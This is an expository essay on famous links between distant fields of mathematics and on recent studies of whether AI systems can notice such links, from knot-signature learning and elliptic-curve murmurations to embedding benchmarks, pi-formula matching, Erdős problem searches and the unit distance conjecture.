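For points scattered at random, the answer would be b − a. Between distances 0 and 0.1, that is 0.1, but Montgomery's formula gives about 0.001, so zeros are very rarely that close together.

Montgomery met the physicist Freeman Dyson while visiting the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to *Universality for mathematical and physical systems*, Dyson wrote down the formula before Montgomery could describe it and asked whether that was his result. But according to *L-functions and random matrices*, Montgomery gave the formula and Dyson recognised it. Montgomery's 1973 paper, quoted in *Combinatorial Structures in Random Matrix Theory Predictions for L-Functions* (2018), says only that Dyson had "drawn my attention" to the match. Dyson knew the formula from random matrices, which physicists used to model energy levels. About ten years earlier,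 he had found that it describes the spacing of these matrices' eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors.

Montgomery proved only part of his conjecture. He measured the spacing with a function F(α), where larger values of α correspond to finer detail. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, he proved that F(α) is essentially equal to α for α between 0 and 1. He conjectured that it stays at 1 for all larger α.

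Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh removed the assumption of the Riemann hypothesis from Montgomery's theorem in *An unconditional Montgomery Theorem for Pair Correlation of Zeros* (2023). *Zeta Zeros in a Narrow Vertical Box* (2026) notes that Montgomery's original proof needed only minor changes. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that all four of his computer checks of the proof finished without errors.

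Some results that depended on these hypotheses are now unconditional theorems. For example, *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) cites work by Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek, who showed that at least 19/27 of the zeros (about 70 percent) are simple, meaning that they are not repeated. Their proof assumed the Riemann hypothesis and a second statement that follows from the generalised version.

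But even a proof that the zeros lie on a line would not tell us how they are spaced along it, and the conjecture for α greater than 1 is still open. The main evidence for it is numerical. In *Notes on Pair Correlation of Zeros and Prime Numbers*, Goldston recalls that the subject developed slowly until Andrew Odlyzko's computations in the 1980s convinced even the most sceptical. *A computational history of prime numbers and Riemann zeros* (2018) reproduces a later computation in which Odlyzko used 200 million zeros near the 10²³rd, and the data agreed with the formula to within about 0.002.

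### From operator algebras to knots

Vaughan Jones worked on von Neumann algebras, which consist of operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. In 1982 he lectured on them in Geneva. According to *On the Jones Polynomial* (2021), a graduate student, Didier Hatt-Arnold, pointed out that some of Jones's equations resembled those for braids.

A braid is a row of strands that cross over and under one another. Write σ₁ for crossing the first two strands and σ₂ for crossing the second and third. Then σ₁σ₂σ₁ = σ₂σ₁σ₂, because a strand can slide past the point where the other two cross. Jones had found elements of his algebras that satisfy the same equation, but he did not know why. Birman (2022), in *Algebra, Topology and the discoveries of Vaughan Jones*, writes that Jones asked mathematicians in several places without success. His report on a 1983 talk in Kyoto contains nearly everything he needed,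 but she sees no sign in it that he was thinking about knots.

In early 1984 he mentioned the problem over tea to Caroline Series, who suggested he consult Birman. They met at Columbia University on 14 May.

Joining the top of each strand in a braid to the bottom gives a knot or a link (several loops tangled together), and every knot arises in this way. Different braids can give the same knot, however. Birman told Jones about a theorem of Andrei Markov that says exactly when this happens. Two braids give the same knot or link if one can turn one into the other by two moves:

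- taking a piece off one end of the braid and attaching it to the other end;
- adding or removing an outer strand that crosses its neighbour once.

Jones had a function on braids, called a trace, for which tr(ab) = tr(ba), so the first move never changes its value. The second move multiplies the trace by a fixed factor, and Jones realised that he could rescale his algebra to cancel that factor. This gave him a polynomial that depends only on the knot. He had gone home from the first meeting "somewhat depressed", as *History of Knot Theory* quotes him, but brought the polynomial to the next one, on 22 May.

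Neither Jones nor Birman knew whether his polynomial was new, since it looked much like the well-known Alexander polynomial. Birman had a family of braids in her filing cabinet for which the Alexander polynomial is trivial. Jones's polynomial was not trivial for them, so it had to be different. The simplest knot, the trefoil, and its mirror image also have the same Alexander polynomial, t − 1 + t⁻¹, but different Jones polynomials, t + t³ − t⁴ and t⁻¹ + t⁻³ − t⁻⁴.

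Within months, several groups had found more general polynomials. But Birman says it is an open problem which topological features of a knot the Jones polynomial captures. When she wrote, nobody knew whether a knotted loop could have the same Jones polynomial as an unknotted one.

### Counting curves with string theory

The quintic threefold is the set of solutions of a general equation of degree 5 in four-dimensional projective space (ordinary complex space with points at infinity added). Geometers had long wanted to know how many rational curves (curves that one can trace out with polynomials) of each degree lie on it. Hermann Schubert found 2,875 lines in the nineteenth century, and Sheldon Katz counted 609,250 curves of degree 2 in 1986.

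String theorists had a different reason to study the quintic. Their theory needs six extra dimensions, and the quintic is one of the shapes, called Calabi–Yau threefolds, that these dimensions could form. They suspected that such shapes come in pairs that give the same physics. The original argument for this was weak, Philip Candelas says in an interview with the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute (SMRI, 2024). Two of his students, Monika Lynker and Rolf Schimmrigk, then constructed thousands of examples and plotted two numbers that describe each one. The plot was almost symmetric, and it would be fully symmetric if every shape had a partner with the two numbers swapped. The quintic's numbers are 1 and 101, and those of its partner, or mirror, are 101 and 1.

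In 1991 Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes used the mirror to count curves. If nₖ is the number of curves of degree k, a certain physical quantity on the quintic should be

5 + n₁q + (8n₂ + n₁)q² + (27n₃ + n₁)q³ + …

This quantity is very hard to calculate on the quintic but fairly easy on the mirror, where it comes from a differential equation. *Introduction to Classical Mirror Symmetry* (Cox, 2020) gives the answer as 5 times a product of three factors. To first order these are 1 + 3125q, 1 − 240q and 1 − 2310q, so the coefficient of q is 5 × (3125 − 240 − 2310) = 2,875, the number of lines. The next two coefficients are 4,876,875 and 8,564,575,000. Subtracting 2,875 from each, then dividing the first result by 8 and the second by 27, gives 609,250, which agrees with Katz, and 317,206,375.

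Nobody had yet confirmed a count of cubic curves. But a random whole number would have only a 1 in 27 chance of making n₃ a whole number, and the test becomes stricter as the degree rises. In *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, Morrison quotes the physicists as finding this divisibility more persuasive than the two counts they had matched.

The Norwegian mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme then calculated the number of cubics by established methods and got a very different answer. Candelas recalls that algebraic geometers sided with the Norwegians and physicists with the prediction. It took a year to find the cause, an elementary mistake in one of the Norwegians' computer programs. Once they corrected it, the numbers agreed, and the geometer Herb Clemens sent an email saying "Physics wins". Morrison's paper still has the sentence about "difficulties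 with n₃", with "Not any more!!" after it.

The physicists had not proved their formula, and stating it rigorously required new theory. Maxim Kontsevich defined the counts using what he called stable maps, and Alexander Givental proved the formula in 1996. Kontsevich's definition gives the actual number of curves up to degree 9, but Cox notes that at degree 10 it exceeds the true number by 6 × 17,601,000.

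### How the four links began

| Link | What people noticed | Time to a proof | New theory for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshine | Two numbers that differ by 1 | 14 years from McKay's remark | Vertex operator algebras and Borcherds's Lie algebras |
| Zeta zeros and random matrices | The same formula in both subjects | Unproved after 54 years | Unknown |
| Jones polynomial | The braid equation in an operator algebra | 2 years from the Geneva lecture | None beyond Jones's earlier work |
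| Mirror symmetry | Different shapes that give the same physics | 5 years from the 1991 prediction | Stable maps and the counts they define |

Only moonshine began with a bare numerical coincidence. Montgomery and Dyson had the same formula, which is much less likely to happen by accident than a match between numbers. Jones also had a formula that matched one in another field, but he made no progress with it until he met Birman. In mirror symmetry, a physical argument came first, and the matching numbers were a test of it.

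The Jones polynomial is the hardest case for both the argument from breadth and the argument from new theory. Its proof used a published theorem and a rescaling, so a link can transform a field without any new theory at the start. Jones had already cited Birman's book, which contains a full proof of Markov's theorem, in his Kyoto report. He had access to the theorem and lacked only a reason to think that it was the one he needed. This counts against the argument from breadth, although the link seems to be the kind that someone who had read everything would find. A language model would have to identify the theorem as the one needed, as well as find it.

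Moonshine and mirror symmetry fit Gangloff's distinction better. Anyone who knew the right numbers on both sides could compare them, but the proofs required structures that mathematicians had to invent. In mirror symmetry even the comparison was difficult, because mathematicians and physicists could hardly understand each other. De la Ossa and Candelas remember mathematicians who would talk to physicists only behind a closed office door. The geometer Victor Batyrev lectured at CERN on a construction that later changed the direction of their work for years, but Candelas thinks nobody in the audience followed it. Katz eventually explained it to them. One might hope that a widely read AI could provide this sort of translation.

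### Resemblances that led elsewhere

These four cases are famous because they worked, so they are weak evidence of how often a striking resemblance turns out to be important. Estimating that would also require knowing how many equally striking resemblances turned out to be unimportant, and mathematicians rarely publish those.

McKay noticed two other coincidences besides the one that led to moonshine, and the three had different outcomes. He saw that the cube root of the j-function has coefficients beginning 248 and 4,124, and that 248 is the dimension of the Lie group E₈. Victor Kac and Lepowsky explained this almost at once. He also noticed that multiplying two elements from a certain class in the Monster always gives an element of one of nine types, with orders 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. The same nine numbers label a standard diagram associated with E₈. Twenty-five years after moonshine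 began, Gannon still knew of no explanation for this.

Some apparent patterns are false. The Leech lattice is an arrangement of points in 24 dimensions, and a certain ratio of functions can be defined for each of its symmetries. Conway and Norton also remarked in their moonshine paper that this ratio always seemed to be one of the moonshine series, but this fails for 15 of the 202 types of symmetry.

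A much more ambitious attempt to build on a resemblance failed in physics. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, saw Peter Guthrie Tait's experiments with smoke rings and was impressed by how stable the rings were. In 1867 he proposed that atoms are knotted vortices in the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. According to the American Physical Society, different knots would correspond to different elements and their spectra. *Kelvin's Vortex Theory of the Atom* quotes him as writing that the variety of knots was "more than sufficient" to account for all known matter. This was also a weakness, because a theory with an unlimited supply of knots can fit any list of elements. Kragh nevertheless argues in *The Vortex Atom* that it was a serious attempt at a theory of matter.

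Thomson had given up the vortex theory of atoms by 1890, according to nLab's *On Vortex Atoms*. But Tait had spent ten years listing knots in the hope of matching them with elements, and his tables began the mathematical classification of knots. Although the theory was wrong about atoms, it helped create the field in which Jones made his discovery a century later.

In moonshine, mirror symmetry and the study of zeta zeros, people could test a resemblance long before they could prove it, by computing another coefficient, another curve count or another few million zeros. Nobody could test Tait's knot tables this way, because the theory did not predict which knot was hydrogen. An easy test of this kind would be especially valuable for links that an AI proposes, since a system that compares millions of pairs will also find many accidental matches.

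### Whether work that crosses fields is more influential

Citation counts avoid some of the bias of famous examples because they also cover ordinary papers. In *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and scientific impact* (2009), Larivière and Gingras analysed all papers from 2000 in Web of Science, a large citation database. They measured a paper's interdisciplinarity by the percentage of its references that were to journals in other disciplines. Across all disciplines combined, they found no clear relation between this percentage and how often a paper was cited. In some disciplines, more interdisciplinary papers had higher citation impact, but in every discipline, papers with very low or very high percentages had low impact.

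*Bibliometric analysis on mathematics, 3 snapshots* (2021) looks at mathematics papers from 2005, 2010 and 2015. Web of Science assigns many of them to a second research area, such as physics or computer science. These papers averaged between 0.7 and 2.8 times as many citations as all mathematics papers from the same year, depending on the second area. Engineering and operations research tied for the lowest figure in both 2005 and 2010.

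These differences may reflect citation habits more than the value of crossing fields. Larivière and Gingras found that papers drawing on disciplines that cite heavily get more citations from those disciplines. Both studies also classify work too coarsely to detect links within mathematics. Operator algebras and knot theory both count as mathematics, so the Jones polynomial, which links them, would not register as crossing fields. Averages could also miss the most important pattern, in which most attempts to link fields have little influence and a very few have an enormous amount.

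## Tests of whether AI notices patterns and equivalent statements across fields

McKay, Dyson and Jones each noticed a resemblance before anyone had a theorem to prove. Researchers have since tried to get machines to do the same. They have trained networks to predict one mathematical quantity from others, tested whether models place equivalent statements close together, and searched the literature for matching formulas and forgotten solutions. These studies vary widely in how much of the noticing the machine did.

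### A knot's signature and its geometry

The best-known early attempt is the knot experiment that Gangloff cites. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) tried to connect an algebraic and a geometric way of studying knots. The algebraic way includes the signature, a whole number that comes from a matrix describing a surface whose edge is the knot. The geometric way studies the space around the knot, which for most knots has a natural hyperbolic geometry, where the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Volumes and certain lengths in this geometry depend only on the knot.

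The team suspected that the signature was related to hyperbolic geometry, although no relation was known. They generated about 2.7 million knots and trained a neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric quantities. On knots it had not seen in training, the network was right 78 percent of the time, against a baseline of 25 percent, and was never off by more than 2.

This showed that a relation existed, but not what it was. The team then measured how much the network's error changed when they changed each input slightly. Changing an input that the network doesn't use has no effect on the error. Three numbers had the largest effect, and a second network that received only those three was just as accurate. The three numbers describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot. A loop around the tube corresponds to a complex number μ, and a loop along it corresponds to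 a real number λ.

The mathematicians combined the three numbers into one quantity, the real part of λ/μ, which they called the natural slope. A path that leaves the loop around the tube at a right angle and goes straight until it meets the loop again travels once along the knot, minus some multiple of the loop. That multiple is the slope. The signature was roughly half the slope, and a straight-line fit using the slope alone was also right 78 percent of the time.

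The team first conjectured that twice the signature differs from the slope by less than c₁ × volume + c₂, for some constants c₁ and c₂. Several large data sets supported this. But the mathematicians suspected that knots made from certain braids might violate it, so they generated about 36,000 of those and found counterexamples. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) proves a corrected version, in which the difference is at most

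c × volume / (injectivity radius)³.

The injectivity radius is small when the space contains a very short loop. A radius of 0.1, for example, makes the bound 1,000 times as large as a radius of 1 does. The first conjecture did not account for knots whose spaces contain such short loops.

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, divides the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two of them. He argues that machine learning's only result was that three of the inputs largely predict the signature, and that conventional statistics would probably have revealed this too. The team was surprised that people had overlooked such a simple connection in a heavily studied subject. These views are compatible, because the relation was easy to detect once someone had put both kinds of quantity in one table, but apparently nobody had done that before.

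The network contributed more in the team's other project. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, a certain kind of graph determines a polynomial that is important in the study of symmetry. The graphs in the team's data had up to 362,880 nodes. Using the same technique to analyse the network, the team found that one type of edge mattered unusually much, although the network had not received the labels that identify these edges. This surprised the mathematicians and led them to a way of splitting the graph into two parts, and to a formula that gives the polynomial from those parts. They proved that every graph has at least one split for which the formula works. If it works for every split, as the team's checks on about three million graphs suggest, the conjecture is true. The network did detect a pattern, but only after people had chosen which graphs and polynomials to compare and had a long-standing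 reason to believe they were linked.

### Murmurations of elliptic curves

The next discovery was more accidental. The rank of an elliptic curve is 0 if the curve has finitely many rational points, and otherwise it measures how many independent points are needed to generate the rest. The rank is hard to compute, but the numbers a_p are easy. By December 2020, Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had trained machine-learning programs that predicted the rank with high accuracy from the L-series, whose coefficients include the a_p. According to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024), the three did not know why the programs worked so well, and Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out.

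Pozdnyakov took curves with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000. For each prime p, he averaged a_p over the curves of rank 0 and, separately, over those of rank 1. Both averages rose and fell in waves as p increased, and one wave was roughly the mirror image of the other. One might have expected both averages to stay close to 0, perhaps a little lower for rank 1, because curves of higher rank tend to have more points modulo primes. The pattern does not show up in a single curve. For y² + y = x³ − x, which has rank 1, the first ten values of a_p are −2, −3, −2, −1, −5, −2, 0, 0, 2 and 6.

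Pozdnyakov recalls that at first he was just happy to have finished the assignment. It was Lee who saw that the picture was surprising. Oliver thought it looked like a flock of starlings, so they called the waves murmurations.

Luck played a large part. The curves came from LMFDB, which sorts them by conductor, and averaging over curves sorted in most other ways would have hidden the waves. Similar equations can have very different conductors. The conductor of y² = x³ − 11x + 6 is 17, but changing the minus sign to a plus gives a curve of conductor 100,736. Pozdnyakov was also inexperienced and did not rescale a_p, as experts usually do to stop its possible size from growing with p. Rescaling would have made the waves much less visible.

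He, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Murmurations* that the crucial step was choosing how to represent and average the data, more than training any complicated model. Standard tools for interpreting neural networks detect the waves, but a much stronger signal, already known to number theorists, dominates the results. Someone relying only on these tools might well have concluded that the network had learned nothing new. The machine's main contribution was to predict the rank so well that its success needed an explanation.

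Andrew Sutherland, who helps run LMFDB, then computed data for more than a billion curves. He found that the waves depend on p divided by the conductor. For example, if an average crosses zero at p = 1,000 for conductors near 10,000, it should cross zero at about p = 10,000 for conductors near 100,000. He also found murmurations in other families of L-series, including those of modular forms. *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) lists several more families where people have since observed or proved them.

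In October 2023 Nina Zubrilina, then a doctoral student at Princeton, proved an explicit formula for the waves in modular forms. Her result comes close to explaining the original observation, because elliptic curves over the rationals are modular. But the forms that match elliptic curves are a tiny part of the family she averaged over. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (Sawin and Sutherland, 2025) explains that trace formulas make it possible to calculate averages over whole families of forms, but do not help with averages over only the forms that come from elliptic curves.

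Sawin and Sutherland proved the first result for elliptic curves that does not depend on other conjectures, but they had to change the problem. They sorted curves by height, which measures the size of a and b in y² = x³ + ax + b, replaced primes with whole numbers that have no small prime factors, and averaged over a fixed, smoothly weighted range of these numbers. Kumar (2026), in *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*, shows that the range can be narrower in a simpler version that includes all whole numbers. For curves of height up to X, it can shrink by a factor of almost X^(3/10), which is about 1,000 when X is 10¹⁰. Kumar says he wrote the paper without AI. Sawin and Sutherland's proposed formula for primes was still a conjecture in November 2026.

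Murmurations are better evidence about whether AI can notice patterns than about whether it can link distant fields. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture had already connected the rank with the numbers a_p, although nobody had predicted the waves. Yang-Hui He counts murmurations and the knot result among the few discoveries that come close to passing the Birch Test. Neither meets the test's first condition, that no human chooses the data.

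### Whether models place equivalent statements together

In both of these cases, people already had numbers to compare. Often, though, the two sides of a link are sentences written in different vocabularies. Embedding models can compare these with little computation. Such a model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions. Training is meant to place texts with similar meanings close together. Once a computer has embedded every theorem in a library, it can look for neighbours using simple arithmetic. If equivalent theorems were close together, an unexpectedly close pair from different fields would suggest a link.

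Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, tested whether this works. They chose nine pairs of fields that describe the same ideas differently, such as measure theory and probability, or graph theory and linear algebra. For each pair of fields, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write 30 pairs of equivalent statements. They then edited the statements to make the wording less similar and had GPT-5.5 check them, which produced a set of 270 pairs called MELD. One pair defines the identity map, first in set theory as the map that sends every element to itself, and then in category theory, without mentioning elements, as an arrow that leaves any other arrow unchanged when the two are combined.

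The team then embedded all 540 statements and looked for each one's partner among its nearest neighbours. A random guess would put the partner first about 0.2 percent of the time. These are the results for five of the eight models, as percentages of statements:

| Model | Partner is nearest | Among nearest 5 | Among nearest 10 | Among nearest 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 2.8 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 31.7 |
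| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 17.0 | 47.8 | 63.0 | 78.1 |
| The same model after the team's training | 27.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 | 89.8 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 25.0 | 62.8 | 77.4 | 88.9 |
| The same model after the team's training | 28.9 | 63.7 | 77.2 | 89.8 |

The best existing model ranked a statement's partner first for only a quarter of the statements. A plot of the statements about vector spaces and modules shows two clusters, one for each vocabulary, when it should show 30 close pairs. All the mathematics is in a basic graduate curriculum, so unfamiliar material is unlikely to explain the poor results.

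For its own training, the team used 118,334 statements from Mathlib, each in several versions, including Lean code and an English summary. The training moved versions of the same statement closer together and different statements further apart. It improved the results on MELD, even though it included no deliberate translations between fields. Henry Kvinge, one of the team, suggests in *Can AI Help Us Find Hidden Connections Across Mathematics?* that reconciling formal and informal versions makes a model rely more on mathematical meaning. The weaker model's score for first place rose by about ten percentage points. The stronger model's rose by only about four, and its score for the nearest ten did not improve. Both trained models also became worse at recognising duplicate questions on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians.

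Whether these scores are good enough depends on the size of the library. With 540 statements, a person could read the ten nearest neighbours of each one and find most of the partners. After training, the weaker model ranked the partner about tenth on average, which is roughly the top 2 percent. Other researchers already use embeddings to search nine million theorems, and the top 2 percent of those would be more than 160,000. This comparison somewhat understates the models' precision, because most theorems in a real library would be about unrelated subjects and easier to rule out. But it suggests that embeddings are not yet precise enough to find unknown links by themselves.

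*MathNet* (2026) reports similar results on a larger collection of mathematical problems. Even the strongest embedding models ranked an equivalent problem first only about 5 percent of the time, and they often failed because they matched words such as "triangle" or "polynomial". One of them had the equivalent problem among its first five results 69 percent of the time, which suggests that a few problems with similar wording tend to rank above it.

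### Hundreds of formulas for π

A computer can do much better when there is an exact test of whether two statements are related. *From Euler to AI* (Raz, Shalyt and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test for formulas that calculate π. Hundreds of these formulas exist, and people sometimes rediscover them. Lord Brouncker found one in 1656, and it appeared again in 1999.

The team started with 455,050 papers, which contained about 278 million mathematical expressions. Of these expressions, 121,662 included the symbol π, but most did not calculate it. The language models GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o picked out likely formulas for π and translated them into code. The team then ran the code and kept only the formulas that produced π, because GPT-4o sometimes got a formula's value wrong. In the end they had 385 formulas.

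The next step was to rewrite each formula as the simplest rule that produces each approximation from the previous ones. Some formulas that look different turn out to follow the same rule. For example, two papers give

π/2 = Σ n! / (3 × 5 × … × (2n + 1)), starting at n = 0,

π/2 = Σ 2ⁿ / (n × C(2n, n)), starting at n = 1,

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n. Both sums are 1 + 1/3 + 2/15 + 2/35 + …, term by term. This step alone reduced the 385 formulas to 153.

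Other relations are less obvious. Leibniz's formula is π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …, and another paper in the collection gives π − 3 as the alternating sum of 1/(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)), which begins 1/6 − 1/30 + 1/84. One can connect these two by hand, because

1/(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)) = 1/n + 1/(n + 1) − 4/(2n + 1).

In the alternating sum, the first two terms on the right cancel from one n to the next and leave 1. The last term gives −4(1/3 − 1/5 + …), which is −4(1 − π/4) = π − 4 by Leibniz's formula. The total is π − 3.

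To find such transformations, the team's algorithm first compares how quickly two formulas converge and how good their approximations are for the size of the fractions they use. If these measures are compatible, it looks for a matrix that turns one rule into the other. Finding such a matrix proves that the formulas are related. The algorithm found relations for 360 of the 385 formulas. One of these relations connects a series Ramanujan published in 1914 with a series from a 2020 paper.

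It also derived 166 of the formulas from a single object, a three-dimensional grid with matrices attached to its steps. The product of the matrices along a path depends only on the path's endpoints, and each direction through the grid can give a formula for π. The grid also produces formulas that were not in the collection, including some that converge faster by the team's measure. The team did not get the idea from a language model, as earlier research had already introduced grids of this kind.

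The team mainly used language models to read papers, but also gave two of them ten pairs of formulas that the algorithm had proved equivalent. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised eight of the equivalences and proved five, while GPT-4o did much worse. Both models are old by now, so these results are little guide to current ones. The method may remain useful for longer, with a language model collecting candidates from far more papers than a person could read and an exact algorithm removing the accidental matches. It would be harder to do the same for links between distant fields, because these formulas all calculate the same number and fit into the same kind of rule, while two theorems from different fields seldom have such a common form.

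### Forgotten solutions to Erdős problems

Another way to look for links is to start with an open problem and check whether someone has already solved it without anyone realising. Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems is well suited to this, because "open" there often means only that at least one mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and found none.

OpenAI's GPT-5 found the ten forgotten solutions in 2025 through such a search. According to Sawhney and Sellke's chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the model also found published partial progress on ten other problems and a misprint in the statement of another.

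A team led by Google DeepMind then tried every problem that was still listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that their AI agent, Aletheia, worked on 700 problems between 2 and 9 December 2025. A part of the agent that checks proofs judged 212 of its answers potentially correct. Human mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200 of these:

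- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were correct, but answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one.
- 13 correctly answered the intended problem.

Aletheia found existing solutions in the literature for five of the 13 problems. For another four, it produced a solution and people later found one already in print. The remaining four answers seemed to be new, though two of them solved only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of these four deserved its own research paper.

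Deciding what was new took the team longer than checking the proofs. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but they and others kept finding earlier work, which reduced the number to four. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known about the problem. Problem 397 was almost the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team concludes that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

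We cannot tell whether Aletheia worked out the connections in its four rediscoveries or reproduced solutions it had already learned. The team read the record of its reasoning and saw no sign that it had copied the published solutions. But the model could have learned them in training, directly or through other texts, and the team warns of "subconscious plagiarism". This uncertainty matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model could find a link that nobody has written down than to someone who only wants the problem solved.

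A model can also solve a problem without noticing that it has already been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to find a proof for Problem 333. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Aletheia, a different AI system, had already found in the literature that the problem was solved.

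### How noticing compares with solving

Each Erdős search began with a problem someone had written down, and the knot project began with two sets of quantities that mathematicians had chosen. MELD comes closest to leaving both sides of the link open, since any statement could be the partner of any other. The best model's first choice was right only 29 percent of the time, but MELD tests small embedding models. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs, so a large language model can restate a result in another field's vocabulary when asked. None of these studies tested whether it would do so without being asked.

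Starting from a known problem makes the search far smaller, because a system only has to compare that problem with each theorem in a library, not every theorem with every other. The problem also provides a test, since people can check whether a proposed proof settles it. Even with these advantages, only 13 of the 200 answers that people graded in the Google DeepMind study were both correct and relevant. A system that reported every resemblance it found would probably have a lower success rate, and people would also have to decide which of the true resemblances mattered. Lee could tell that murmurations mattered because he knew what number theorists would have expected the averages to look like.

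Gangloff distinguishes claims that people reach by noticing a pattern from claims that they pursue because the claim's truth would give them something else they want. Murmurations are a clear example of the first kind. Language models may be better suited to the second, because solving a problem gives them a reason to search distant fields for a theorem, and a working proof shows that the theorem is useful. If so, the links that models find are most likely to appear in their solutions to problems that people have given them.

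## A geometry problem solved with number theory: the unit distance conjecture

In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a link of this kind while working on a well-known problem in plane geometry, which is to arrange n points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how fast the maximum number of such pairs grows with n, and he conjectured that a square grid with carefully chosen spacing is essentially the best arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that the unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The disproof uses algebraic number theory, the study of number fields and of how numbers factor in them.

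### Erdős's grid and the old bounds

In a grid with spacing 1, a typical point has four neighbours at distance 1, so n points form about 2n such pairs. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the spacing so that some diagonal distances also equal 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* illustrates this with a spacing of 1/5, which gives a typical point 12 neighbours at distance 1. Four are five steps away in a straight line, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5².

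For a spacing of 1/√m, a point has one neighbour for every way of writing m as a² + b², counting different signs and orders separately. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum has eight versions, so m = 65 gives 16 neighbours. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways (4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24²), so m = 1,105 gives 32 neighbours.

The count doubles because of how primes factor when the grid points are treated as Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The squared length of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi). Some primes are products of this form, for example 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives a number with squared length 65. Two of the four choices give 4 + 7i and 8 − i. Multiplying by i, −1 or −i rotates a number without changing its length, so there are 16 numbers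 with squared length 65. Every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 has such a pair of factors, and each new prime of this type in m doubles the number of neighbours.

But each new prime also makes m larger. The grid must be at least √m steps wide, so it needs at least about m points. The last column below gives the power to which m must be raised to get the number of neighbours.

| m | Prime factors | Neighbours | Power of m |
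|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5, 13 | 16 | 0.66 |
| 1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 32 | 0.49 |
| 32,045 | 5, 13, 17, 29 | 64 | 0.40 |
| 1,185,665 | 5, 13, 17, 29, 37 | 128 | 0.35 |
| 48,612,265 | 5, 13, 17, 29, 37, 41 | 256 | 0.31 |

The number of neighbours grows without limit, but the power in the last column tends to 0, because the primes keep getting larger and each new one only doubles the count. Erdős's grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement can keep the exponent above any fixed number greater than 1 as n grows.

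In the other direction, Erdős noted that two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, which limits the number of pairs to about n^(3/2). Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has lowered it since. Most experts still believed the conjecture, partly because a theorem by Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann implies that it holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

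### The new construction

The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system. For example, a and b in a + bi can be numbers such as 1 + √2 as well as whole numbers. Among the Gaussian integers, 17 is the product of a single pair, 4 + i and 4 − i. In the larger system, 17 = (5 + 2√2)(5 − 2√2), and each of these factors is itself the product of a pair, because 5 + 2√2 = (1 + √2)² + (√2)² and 5 − 2√2 = (1 − √2)² + (√2)². Choosing one number from each pair and multiplying them gives four possible products, whereas the single pair gave only two choices. One of the new products is −3 + (2√2)i, whose squared length is 9 + 8 = 17.

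The construction uses much larger fields than this one. Let L be a number field of degree f, meaning that it takes f rational numbers to specify each element. (For the numbers a + b√2, f is 2.) L must also be totally real, meaning that the roots that generate it are all real. A prime splits completely in L if it behaves as 17 does in the example. Each such prime provides f pairs of factors and therefore 2ᶠ choices, so t of them provide 2ᵗᶠ choices. Erdős needed a larger prime for each doubling, but here the number of choices grows with f while the primes stay the same.

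To get a distance of exactly 1, one divides a number by its conjugate. For example,

(−3 + 2√2i)/(−3 − 2√2i) = (1 − 12√2i)/17,

which has length 1 because 1² + (12√2)² = 289 = 17². The length is still 1 if we replace √2 by −√2 throughout.

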